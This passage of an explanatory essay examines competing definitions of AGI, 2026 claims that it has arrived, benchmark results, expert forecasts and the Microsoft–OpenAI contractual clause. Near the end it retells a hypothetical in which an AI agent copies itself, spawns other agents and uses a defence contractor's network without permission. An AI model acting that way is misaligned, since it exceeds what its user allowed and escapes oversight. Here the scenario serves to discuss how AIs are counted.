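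The terms are meant to prevent several ways of cheating. Ten completely separate programs don't count, so nobody can win with a collection of single-task systems like Deep Blue. Adapting a system to a task is allowed if the cost is modest, and the two men suggest a million dollars of computation and ten person-weeks of work. Both men have to approve the judges.

Even so, they had to revise the list. They originally required translating any proof in the mathematical literature. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, they limited the task to proofs that build on results already available in computer-checkable form, and set a target of 20 correct translations out of 20. They made the change openly, and it made the task easier for the machines. Phrases such as "Oscar-caliber" are still a matter of taste, so people could still argue about the goalposts during the judging.

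*2025 in AI predictions* records Marcus's forecast that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. *On Progress Toward AGI*, a forum discussion of Astra's release in September 2026, quotes him saying that, to his knowledge, no AI had yet done any of them.

AI now looks close to completing some of the tasks. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are good evidence for the video game task, although the bet requires "almost any" new game, not just small turn-based ones. In the same month, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society reports that, according to OpenAI, a more capable internal model generated the proposed proof, and Astra then helped put it into checkable form and verify it. This is one proof, and the bet asks for 20 from different areas of mathematics.

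Forrester complains that several of the ten tasks describe superintelligence rather than AGI, and it has a point. Roytburg presents the list as illustrating what a well-educated adult can do, but hardly any could write an Oscar-winning screenplay. A system that did everything in the first two rows of the table would complete six tasks and still need two from the last row. Brundage could therefore lose the bet even if AI matched ordinary adults and experts at every task in those two rows.

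## Has AGI arrived, and when is it expected, under each definition?

Marcus and Brundage's bet runs until the end of 2027, but several prominent people declared in 2026 that AGI was already here. Among others who have seen the same systems, some expect it within three years and others around 2050. Much, but not all, of this disagreement comes from people defining AGI differently.

### Who says that AGI has arrived?

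In February 2026, four UC San Diego professors argued in *Nature* that current AI has general intelligence. They were the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and David Danks, who studies the ethics of AI. Erika Johnson, writing for the university, reports their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" current large language models "already constitute AGI". In Chen's words, "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

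The four sort the evidence into three tiers. The conversation tier requires basic literacy and the ability to hold an adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal results in academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. They think leading models have reached both. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which they don't consider necessary for general intelligence because hardly any human makes one. They also don't think a general intelligence has to avoid all mistakes, master every subject or have a body. Communicating almost entirely through text and synthesised speech did not make Stephen Hawking less intelligent.

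The professors are right that AGI shouldn't require more than any individual person can do. But this shows only that some gaps are acceptable, not which ones. The tiers are ordered by how hard people find things, so a machine with uneven abilities could pass both tiers and still forget everything overnight. The professors complain that industry leaders demand "instant learning", which is more than we ask of people. Remembering something overnight is a much smaller demand, and nearly everyone meets it.

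*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the *Nature* article, objects that the four slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The terms are not equivalent, since someone may accept that a model which writes poems, proves theorems and plans holidays has a kind of general intelligence, and still deny that it can do most paid work.

OpenAI's claim was vaguer. When the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, Greg Brockman told journalists that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing" but that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report that Brockman was asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. He replied that the term no longer had any contractual effect, as it had in an earlier agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era", which Axios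 put in its headline.

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement, Brockman wasn't sure whether Astra, the model before it, or the one after it would cross most people's threshold for AGI. The AGI Society quotes a firmer remark: "For me personally, I do think we're there."

On 6 September Jensen Huang posted "AGI has arrived" on social media. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, adds that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, with 400,000 more to come. *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* (TechSpot, 2026) suggests a commercial motive. Such a motive doesn't make the claim false, but Huang's own remarks weaken it. According to TechSpot, on the earnings call for the quarter ending in August he called the milestone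 senseless and said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, which describes narrow AI.

Sam Altman, Brockman's own chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", as Information Age reported.

### How researchers replied

ARC Prize gave Astra a near-perfect score on its unfamiliar games, but wrote in the same announcement that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games test one small family of skills, and whether Astra learned those efficiently depends on whether you measure moves or money. ARC Prize counts moves, and Astra used 51.7% fewer per level than the human baseline. But Astra's best run cost about $19,000 for 55 hidden games, or roughly $340 per game, while the people who took part in ARC Prize's tests were paid about $13 for each game they attempted,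 plus $5 for each one they completed.

There is no generally accepted test for AGI, so for its 10 September report the AGI Society collected tests that researchers had proposed over the decades and looked for Astra's results on each. For some, including the Turing test, it could cite only results from earlier GPT models. The Society also warned against crediting Astra with the achievements of other systems, such as the internal model behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

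Toby Walsh told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive abilities, and that there would probably never be a single test for something general. Rebecca Johnson, an AI governance expert at the University of Sydney, objected to OpenAI's charter because "economically valuable" depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward. She doesn't believe Astra is AGI, arguing that no definition is stable enough to judge it by. That is a good reason to call Brockman's claim unsupported, but not to call it false, because without a usable definition nobody can say that Astra falls short of AGI either.

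Applying one definition at a time avoids this problem. Todd did this with four definitions in early 2026 and concluded that AGI had not arrived under any of them. Some of his evidence is now out of date. He wrote that models often failed at simple web navigation and were worse than human experts at original research. Astra has since helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, improving on the previous record of 240. His other examples are less dated, including his point that models couldn't learn from experience for longer than about a week.

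### What the best public systems can do

The measure closest to ordinary paid work is the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra.

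A score slightly above 50% would match a typical freelancer, provided that the professionals in the index are typical. If two equally good professionals did the same set of jobs, the first one's work would be at least as good as the second one's about half the time, or somewhat more often because ties count. Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% is therefore a little below the level of a typical freelancer, and shouldn't be read as less than half of human ability. Astra, the model that Brockman and Huang were talking about, is much further below that level.

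Office automation results are similar but harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 41.4% on AutomationBench, more than twice the 18.1% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On OSWorld 2.0, where a model operates a computer through its screen, Astra scored 72.6%, with credit for partly finished tasks. The announcement gives no human score for either test, so the results show rapid improvement but not how close Astra is to an office worker. The scores may also change, since OpenAI revised five of its published metrics after the launch, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

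The announcement includes no direct results on long-term memory. The closest test requires the model to find the right one of eight similar items in a very long text. Astra scored 96.3% on texts of between half a million and a million tokens (words or pieces of words). Because the model has the text available during the test, the score doesn't show whether it would remember the text the next day. OpenAI also describes an experimental feature of its programming tool that lets Astra keep notes and search its earlier work during a long job. That could be a useful substitute for memory, but OpenAI doesn't report any measurement of whether Astra can retain what a user teaches it for a week or a month.

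A few tests have measured physical work by AI. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, gave language models control of a simulated humanoid robot and set ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. In the same month, Google DeepMind announced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a real humanoid running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This trial covered one repetitive job, so it provides little evidence about jobs such as plumbing or nursing.

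| Ability | Best result | System | Main limit of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-6 Astra | Tests only problems with answers a computer can check |
| Learning unfamiliar games | 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | Fixed rules and clear endings |
| Paid freelance work | 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index | Claude Fable 5.2 | Covers remote projects only |
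| Office automation | 41.4% on AutomationBench | GPT-6 Astra | No human score in OpenAI's announcement |
| Long-term memory | No direct measurement | None | Searching a long text is a different ability |
| Physical work | 61 of 100 attempts | GPT-6.2 Astra | Ten tasks in a simulation |

The table combines results from three different models, and no single system has shown all of these abilities. If a system with all of them would still fall short of a definition, each of the three models does too. The table also leaves out systems that companies haven't released.

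### Which definitions do they meet?

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI experts and skilled forecasters who answer regular surveys, gives the most exact of the definitions below. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th percentile of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Demis Hassabis's definition requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) explains his proposed "Einstein Test", in which developers train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it derives general relativity. Today's chatbots can't take this test because their training data already covers relativity.

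| Definition | Do public systems meet it? | Deciding evidence |
|---|---|---|
| UC San Diego's conversation and expert tiers | Yes | Olympiad medals, doctoral-level problems, fluent conversation |
| Forrester's first stage | Yes | It requires only supervised work in one domain |
| OpenAI's charter | No | 41.3% of freelance projects, and very little physical work |
| Competent AGI | Not shown | Below a typical professional on freelance work; nobody has tested most cognitive tasks |
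| AGI score of 100% | Almost certainly not | It requires full marks for long-term memory; no published score since GPT-5 |
| Above the median in ten faculties | Unknown | No published results from the full set of tests |
| Minimal AGI | Probably not | Weak long-term memory; no months-long search for other weaknesses |
| ARC Prize's definition | Not shown | Astra learned one family of games, and the definition covers every human skill |
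| LEAP's definition | No | It requires top-tenth performance in every non-physical occupation |
| Hassabis's full range of abilities | Probably not | The same gap in memory |

The verdict under OpenAI's charter is the most awkward for Brockman because the definition is his own company's. His claim fails even if physical work is excluded, since the freelance projects in the index are all remote and Astra matched the professionals on only about a fifth of them. Fable 5.2 doesn't meet the definition either. The charter requires a system to outperform people at most work, and Fable 5.2's 41.3% is less than half, even counting projects on which it only equalled them.

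The answer for Competent AGI is the most borderline, because that level requires only median skill. The best score on the index rose by nearly 39 percentage points in 13 months, so the answer in this row could change soon.

Under some definitions, it's impossible to say whether AGI has arrived. Legg and Hutter's scale has no threshold for AGI, and Goertzel and Pennachin's "reasonable degree" of self-understanding could mean almost anything.

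### How the wording of a question changes the date

A 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts shows how far wording alone can move a forecast. The group asked AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2047. It also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the median answer was 2116. The medians were 69 years apart, even though occupations consist of tasks and a machine that could do every task should be able to do every job.

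The wording of the survey questions is a more likely explanation for the later date than the one Sarma and colleagues give. In a report that language models mostly drafted under human direction, they argue that full automation comes later because it requires economic deployment as well as ability. But the survey told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. The word "task" may have made respondents think of something small and well defined, while "occupation" made them think of the whole job of a surgeon or head teacher. Even with the same definition, the way of asking can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

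The survey is now mainly of historical interest. Its expected date for tasks was already 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey, and its date for occupations was 48 years earlier.

LEAP's most recent forecasts of AGI come from a survey between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median date as 2050. The superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, said 2047. Both dates are forecasts of when more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, so they include the time it takes to build AGI and to persuade the panel.

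They are also conditional on the panel agreeing before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The median date if it does agree is 2050, so the overall chance of agreement by 2050 is only about 40%, half of 80%. The same rough method gives about a 20% chance by 2039.

On 25 November 2026, Shane Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). He could be right even if LEAP's AGI is still decades away, because LEAP's definition is stricter. A minimal AGI could be a mediocre lawyer, but even a machine that beat nearly every lawyer and accountant would fail LEAP's definition if it could do only 80% of a psychotherapist's tasks, or if it cost six times as much as the people it replaced.

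Hassabis said in October 2026 that he expected AGI in two to three years, or late 2028 to late 2029. Earlier that year he had said three to five years, although Kanchwala notes that other outlets give different figures. His forecast is consistent with that of Legg, who works at the same company, since Hassabis has a more demanding definition and a slightly later date.

A forecast can also leave AGI undefined. The *State of AI Report*, which the investor Nathan Benaich published on 8 October 2026, ends its predictions for the next 12 months with "AGI 2027". Benaich marks his predictions every year, and rated the previous year's ten as two correct, five partly correct and three wrong. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Can the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), argues that Benaich won't be able to mark this one. A forecaster should choose a definition in advance because the choice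 decides the answer. Lee considers the defence that, for the same reason, leaving AGI undefined is more honest.

| Forecaster | When | What they forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 (median) |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 (median) |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that its AGI exists | 2050 (median, if before 2100) |
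| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 (median, if before 2100) |
| Benaich | October 2026 | "AGI", undefined | 2027 |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | Full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
| Legg | November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |

### Words or facts?

The argument over whether AGI has arrived is mostly about what the term means. Brockman and ARC Prize had the same test results on the same day. Chen and his colleagues could agree with Walsh about everything Astra can and can't do and still disagree about whether to call it AGI, so further tests of Astra wouldn't settle that disagreement.

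Differences in definition don't explain all the gaps between forecasts. The clearest case is Hassabis and LEAP. His definition demands at least as much ability as LEAP's, especially if it includes matching Einstein, yet his date is about 20 years earlier. LEAP also sets a limit on cost and requires a panel vote, and either could cause a delay. But neither is likely to account for two decades, so Hassabis must expect much faster progress than the median LEAP expert. Part of the difference may be timing, since LEAP asked its questions four months before Astra came out.

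The factual disagreement is clearer when a question has an exact answer, because nobody is arguing about the meaning of "AGI". LEAP asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The superforecasters' median was 2028, the experts' was 2030 and the general public's was 2037. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project also share a definition, an AI that could replace all the programmers at an AI company. In April 2026, according to Lee, Kokotajlo's median date was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. More broadly, Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

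Results so far have supported the people who expected fast progress. When LEAP's survey opened, the longest software tasks that a model could complete with 80% success took a human expert about an hour and a half. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

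*AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Todd underestimated it too. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Their six-month predictions typically took between six and 18 months to come true.

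If Hassabis's forecast were wrong by the same factor, his two to three years would become two to nine, and AGI as he defines it would arrive by 2035 at the latest, 15 years before the LEAP experts' median. But Todd's factor comes from short-term forecasts, many of them about abilities that companies were already working on and could measure. It may not hold for abilities such as long-term memory, which have few published measurements to extrapolate from.

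## Why has disagreement about the definition grown as AI has improved?

Unlike most goals, AGI has become less clear as people have got closer to it. In the 2000s, researchers could work towards AGI for years without settling exactly what it was. Now that AI meets some definitions and not others, people who have seen the same systems disagree about whether AGI exists. The reasons include the concept itself, the way AI has improved, money, and politics.

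### A vague target seen from far away

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When the term was new, people used it mainly to distinguish a distant goal from narrow programs that read postcodes or detected credit card fraud. Every version of the goal lay in roughly the same direction, so the differences between them hardly mattered. Toner argues that today's best systems are inside the cloud. If someone mentions AGI now, one listener may think of a current chatbot with a few tools, and another of an AI that could run civilisation without people.

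The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving explains the change in the same way, and denies that growing disagreement proves the concept incoherent. A vague target can be a good enough guide from far away but not up close. Suppose two people set out for London from a town 500 km to the north, one heading for Heathrow Airport and the other for Greenwich, about 30 km apart on opposite sides of the city. At the start, their directions differ by less than 4 degrees, and they can share a car for hours without noticing that they mean different places. In central London they have to go opposite ways, even though each traveller's destination was clear from the start and hasn't changed.

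This removes one reason to think the concept is incoherent, though it doesn't prove that the concept is coherent. Aguilera Briones is less hopeful that the dispute will ever end, and draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie's idea of an essentially contested concept. Many such concepts come from politics, art and morality, and competent people argue about them endlessly because applying the word also expresses a value judgment. "Intelligence" is at least partly like this. Someone who most admires quick learning may not call a machine intelligent, even though someone who most admires useful work would.

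OpenAI's own descriptions of AGI show how little precision mattered when AGI seemed far off. Its 2018 charter required a system to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A year later, when OpenAI (2019) announced an investment by Microsoft, it described AGI as mastering more fields than any one human, each to the level of a world expert, "like a tool which combines the skills of Curie, Turing, and Bach". In February 2023 it wrote of systems "generally smarter than humans". A system could meet the 2018 description by doing most jobs better than the people who now do them, yet fall far short of the 2019 one. But in 2019 the latest advance OpenAI listed was that neural networks could write text, so nobody had to choose between the descriptions.

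### How jaggedness separates the definitions

The differences between definitions of AGI might never have mattered if AI had advanced evenly. As Toner points out, AI that progressed from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a human might have met all the definitions at about the same time.

One simplified definition of AGI might require a score of 60 in both mathematics and language, and another might also require 60 in long-term memory. A system starts at 30 in all three. If every score rises by 10 points a year, the system meets both definitions after three years. If mathematics and language rise by 15 points a year and memory by only 2, it meets the first definition after two years and the second after 15. Uneven progress therefore exposes a difference between the definitions that would otherwise go unnoticed, and people who use them would disagree for 13 years about whether the system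 is AGI.

Real systems have been closer to the second case, as GPT-5's scores for mathematics and memory showed. A definition that requires every ability can't be met until the slowest-improving one is good enough, while a definition that requires only "most" tasks can be met much earlier.

People's impressions of AI also differ because the same model is more useful in some fields than in others. In 2025, some commentators were already calling OpenAI's model o3 AGI, while others saw only a marginal improvement. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, writing that year in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, guessed that people had different kinds of work in mind. The gap between what a model can do in general and what is useful in practice varies enormously between fields, so a programmer and a nurse could both judge the same model correctly by their own work and reach opposite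 conclusions. "I'll know it when I see it" therefore doesn't work as a test. Toner notes that serious people said they had seen AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others thought it was at least a decade away.

### The Microsoft clause

The definition also began to matter financially. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The prefix mattered because, as OpenAI later explained in a passage quoted by VentureBeat, Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had attained it. The board then had six members, including Toner.

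The 2019 contract became public in 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. The contract defines AGI in almost the same words as the charter, according to The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*. This definition leaves out the much higher standard of Curie, Turing and Bach that appeared in the announcement of the same deal.

The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* complains that the clause was neither concrete nor easily observable. It also inadvertently illustrates the problem by misstating the test as outperforming "most humans at economically valuable work". In the contract, "most" applies to the work, not the humans. A machine that beat every worker at 60% of all paid work, and nobody at the rest, would pass the contract's test but could easily fail the commentary's.

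The $100 billion profit test reportedly came from a later agreement, made in 2023, that the companies had not disclosed. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report by The Information that, under this agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled. This definition makes more sense as protection for an investor than as an account of intelligence, because OpenAI couldn't exclude Microsoft from its best technology until its systems could earn Microsoft's full return.

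In October 2025 the companies signed a new agreement, under which OpenAI could no longer decide alone whether it had achieved AGI. A panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration that it had (OpenAI, 2025). Much depended on the panel's verdict, but OpenAI's announcement didn't define AGI or name the experts. The table shows which terms depended on the verdict and what replaced them six months later.

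| | October 2025 agreement | April 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's payments of a share of its revenue to Microsoft** | Until the panel verified AGI | Until 2030, with a cap on the total |
| **Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods** | Until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| **Microsoft's licence for models and products** | Until 2032, including models built after AGI | Until 2032 |
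| **Exclusivity** | Microsoft had exclusive rights until AGI, including over access to OpenAI's models for other companies' software | Licence no longer exclusive; OpenAI can sell through any cloud provider |

Under the October agreement, OpenAI would have gained from a lenient reading of "AGI" and Microsoft from a strict one. Yet Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had played down the milestone in a podcast. The Decoder noted the irony that deals worth billions still relied on the term.

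On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their contractual definition of AGI, and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it, had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). On 27 April, they changed the terms. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, and Brockman later confirmed that reading. GeekWire, citing The Information, reports that the payments are capped at $38 billion.

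The history of the clause shows that companies can have a large financial interest in a definition, but not that anyone changed the definition because of it. The charter's wording is older than the deal with Microsoft, and the companies removed the trigger before the panel had verified anything. Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026) (roughly, "In fact, AGI won't arrive the way we imagine") notes that prominent declarations of AGI came about four months after the companies removed the clause. By then OpenAI could talk about an AGI era without affecting its contract. But GPT-6 Astra also came out in September, so the timing is weak evidence of a motive.

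Aguilera Briones suggests that a definition is less suitable as a public standard when its author profits from it, though that does not make it false. People would likewise distrust a safety standard written by the company it regulates. People should therefore ask who wrote the definition, who decides whether a system meets it and who can change it. The expert panel improved the answer only to the second question. Governments and investors may act on a declaration of AGI, so whoever controls the definition also has some influence over them.

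### "Super Intelligence" by executive order

A change in the US government's vocabulary had little to do with what AI could do. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order titled "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". According to Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, it directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "superintelligence" and "SI", but left existing legal definitions unchanged for now. The new name became the government's preferred term in official documents and communications, Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*.

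"Superintelligence" normally means a hypothetical intelligence beyond human abilities. Trump's order rebranding AI as "super intelligence" extends the term to software such as an agency's spam filter. He said the technology is "not artificial, it's super" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Some agencies were still writing "AI" in early December.

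The order removed a useful distinction, although it didn't redefine AGI. An official who wrote about superintelligence in 2025 almost certainly meant something that didn't exist yet. Readers now have to work out from context whether the word refers to a future machine or to existing software, such as a program that sorts mail.

### Should people drop the term?

Toner thinks that "AGI" stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT was clearly general in some sense but below human level in most ways. If people only mean that AI still has a long way to go, she recommends that they say so or use "superintelligence". She accepts that "superintelligence" is also vague, but thinks it is still far enough away for this to be harmless. The executive order has made her advice harder to follow, at least in the United States. One of Toner's readers already doubted it because they had seen misleading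 definitions of superintelligence begin to appear.

Toner's better suggestion is that people who expect AI to transform the world at some point should name that point and explain why it matters. She gives four examples. AI that does all of AI research by itself could improve very rapidly. AI as adaptable as people could cause massive and permanent job losses. Self-sufficient AI could operate without people supplying energy or chips, and so could dispense with them. And if AI became conscious, people would have to reconsider how they treat it. These could happen years apart. An AI could run a laboratory's entire research programme while still depending on people for chips, and a government would need different plans for mass unemployment than for self-sufficient AI.

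Specific milestones can also be vague. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, want to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. According to The Decoder, they intend to "define what that means" when the time comes instead of trying to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. The Decoder objects that this lets Altman choose whatever performance goal he likes. "As adaptable as humans" is close to ARC Prize's definition of AGI, so it raises the same questions about which humans and at what cost. There is no agreed test for consciousness. Substitutes such as superhuman adaptable intelligence are vague too, because someone has to judge which tasks are useful. Toner also mentions more vivid milestones, such as civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year, which would be obvious but would come too late to be much use as a warning.

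Narayanan and Kapoor go further and deny that AGI is a milestone. They contrast it with the atomic bomb. Manhattan Project scientists would know whether their bomb worked because it would either explode or not, and it affected the world at once. They argue that no such event will show that AGI has been built, and that its economic effects will take decades, as those of electricity and computing did. Companies first have to develop products, train staff and reorganise their work, and governments have to adapt their laws.

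Narayanan and Kapoor sort definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a fault in each. Some depend on AI's effects on the world, which nobody can check until people use it everywhere. Others depend on whether a machine understands and reasons as people do, which is very hard to observe. The third and most common kind depends on performance in controlled tests, which encourages developers to build systems that do well on the tests without being useful. They conclude that people will recognize AGI only in retrospect.

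Their objection to the first kind of definition, which includes the one in OpenAI's charter, is partly right. They call it a "category error" to test in a laboratory whether a system outperforms people at their jobs. Whether an AI could replace a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether society lets it experiment on patients. But some paid work can be tested without changing the economy. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on real freelance projects, although it leaves out jobs that depend on colleagues, permissions or physical presence.

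The claim about decades is more doubtful. A sufficiently capable AI could do much of the work of fitting itself into a company, whereas electricity couldn't redesign a factory or teach anyone how to use it. If AI did this, earlier technologies would be a poor guide to how fast it will spread. Laws and habits would still slow it down, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's better argument. They admit that they could be wrong about AI that improves itself, and they want early warning systems for it. But they point out that a machine might be AGI without being able to improve itself quickly, or might improve itself quickly without being AGI. Like Toner, they think people should watch for the particular development that worries them.

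Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability, meaning what a system can do, from power, meaning what people allow it to do. Two copies of the same model have the same capability, but one with access to a company's bank account and email has far more power than one that can only answer questions. People couldn't tell from an announcement of AGI which kind of access the system had. Narayanan and Kapoor infer from this distinction that people can keep a highly capable AI as a tool, which is a much stronger claim than the distinction itself. It depends on companies not granting more access whenever a rival does, and they rely on business incentives and regulation to prevent that.

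The claim that a declaration of AGI would have no implications for businesses was too sweeping. When it was made, such a declaration would have had very expensive consequences for Microsoft and OpenAI. But those consequences came from a contract, and the companies removed them within a year.

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on how talk of AGI affects research now than on when AGI will arrive. It identifies six traps and argues that such talk makes them worse.

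| Trap | How it harms research |
|---|---|
| Illusion of Consensus | A shared word hides disagreement about the goal |
| Supercharging Bad Science | Vague concepts lead to claims that no experiment could refute |
| Presuming Value-Neutrality | Researchers treat social and political choices as purely technical |
| Goal Lottery | Luck or money leads the field to adopt a goal without enough merit |
| Generality Debt | Researchers use a tool's flexibility as a reason to postpone difficult decisions |
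| Normalized Exclusion | Some communities and disciplines have no say in choosing the goals |

There is plenty of evidence for the first trap. OpenAI alone used three descriptions of AGI in five years. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite universal intelligence as an example of the third, and Legg and Hutter's formula does include a choice of tasks that looks like pure mathematics. The fourth has a precedent in the long neglect of deep learning, the method behind today's models, while industry funded programs based on hand-written rules. For the fifth, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system can do and its success on data it hasn't seen. They add that most papers don't define the word even when their argument depends on it.

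The evidence that dropping the term would help is weaker. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues acknowledge that these problems exist throughout AI research and argue only that AGI makes them worse. Researchers who chase the top score on a benchmark for its own sake, one of their examples of a goal lottery, could do so just as easily if the term AGI didn't exist. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues sensibly prefer that the field pursue several specific goals. But if it needs a single goal, they propose "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is even vaguer than AGI and at least as open to dispute.

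### The case for keeping it

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't object to contested concepts, and mention privacy and fairness as examples. They cite an argument that disagreement about privacy is desirable because it lets the concept adapt as technology and society change. People can do careful work on fairness without sharing a definition, as long as they state which one they are using, and the same should be possible with AGI.

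Marcus thinks the definition of AGI has been "reasonably clear" for a long time. His main evidence is that Goertzel, Legg and Peter Voss were all satisfied with his 2023 standard of humanlike flexibility and reliability. He thinks Voss probably coined the term independently before Goertzel and Legg did. He also regards OpenAI's "generally smarter than humans" as reasonably consistent with that standard.

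But people can agree on the wording of a definition without agreeing on how to apply it. Around the same time, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis offered Elon Musk a bet on whether AI could pass several tests, including working as a competent cook in any kitchen. Legg's minimal AGI only has to do cognitive tasks. A machine that could do every desk job but couldn't cook might therefore meet Legg's standard and fail Marcus's test, although both men had accepted the same definition.

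Marcus's definition is still useful because it is clear enough to reject many claims about AGI. It rules out collections of single-purpose programs, as well as brilliant systems that can't be trusted to get simple things right. But it doesn't settle the borderline cases, which according to Toner include the best current systems.

There is also a practical reason to keep the term "AGI": the pressures that made it ambiguous would affect any popular replacement, as has already happened with "superintelligence". A new word would also make it harder to compare new forecasts with old ones. Naming the definition each time takes only a few extra words, and a listener who is unsure can ask. But naming a definition isn't enough when money or legal rights depend on whether a machine meets it, because the parties may have good reasons to disagree even if the definition is carefully written. Microsoft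 and OpenAI tried a one-sentence definition, reportedly a profit figure, and then a panel of experts before they settled on calendar dates.

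## What counts as one system?

Choosing a definition of AGI doesn't settle what the definition applies to. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical person in 2030 who lets an AI app speed up a slow home internet connection. The app's agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's AI, and sends out a cluster of small, cheap agents to survey nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives at the person's door because one or more AIs used a defence contractor's network without permission. Nobody can establish which AI did it, or even how many AIs there were. The original agent and its copies could count as one agent, because they started out identical, or as eighteen, because each had its own task and memory. Anyone who claims that AGI will be a single system faces the same counting problem.

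### Five meanings of "single"

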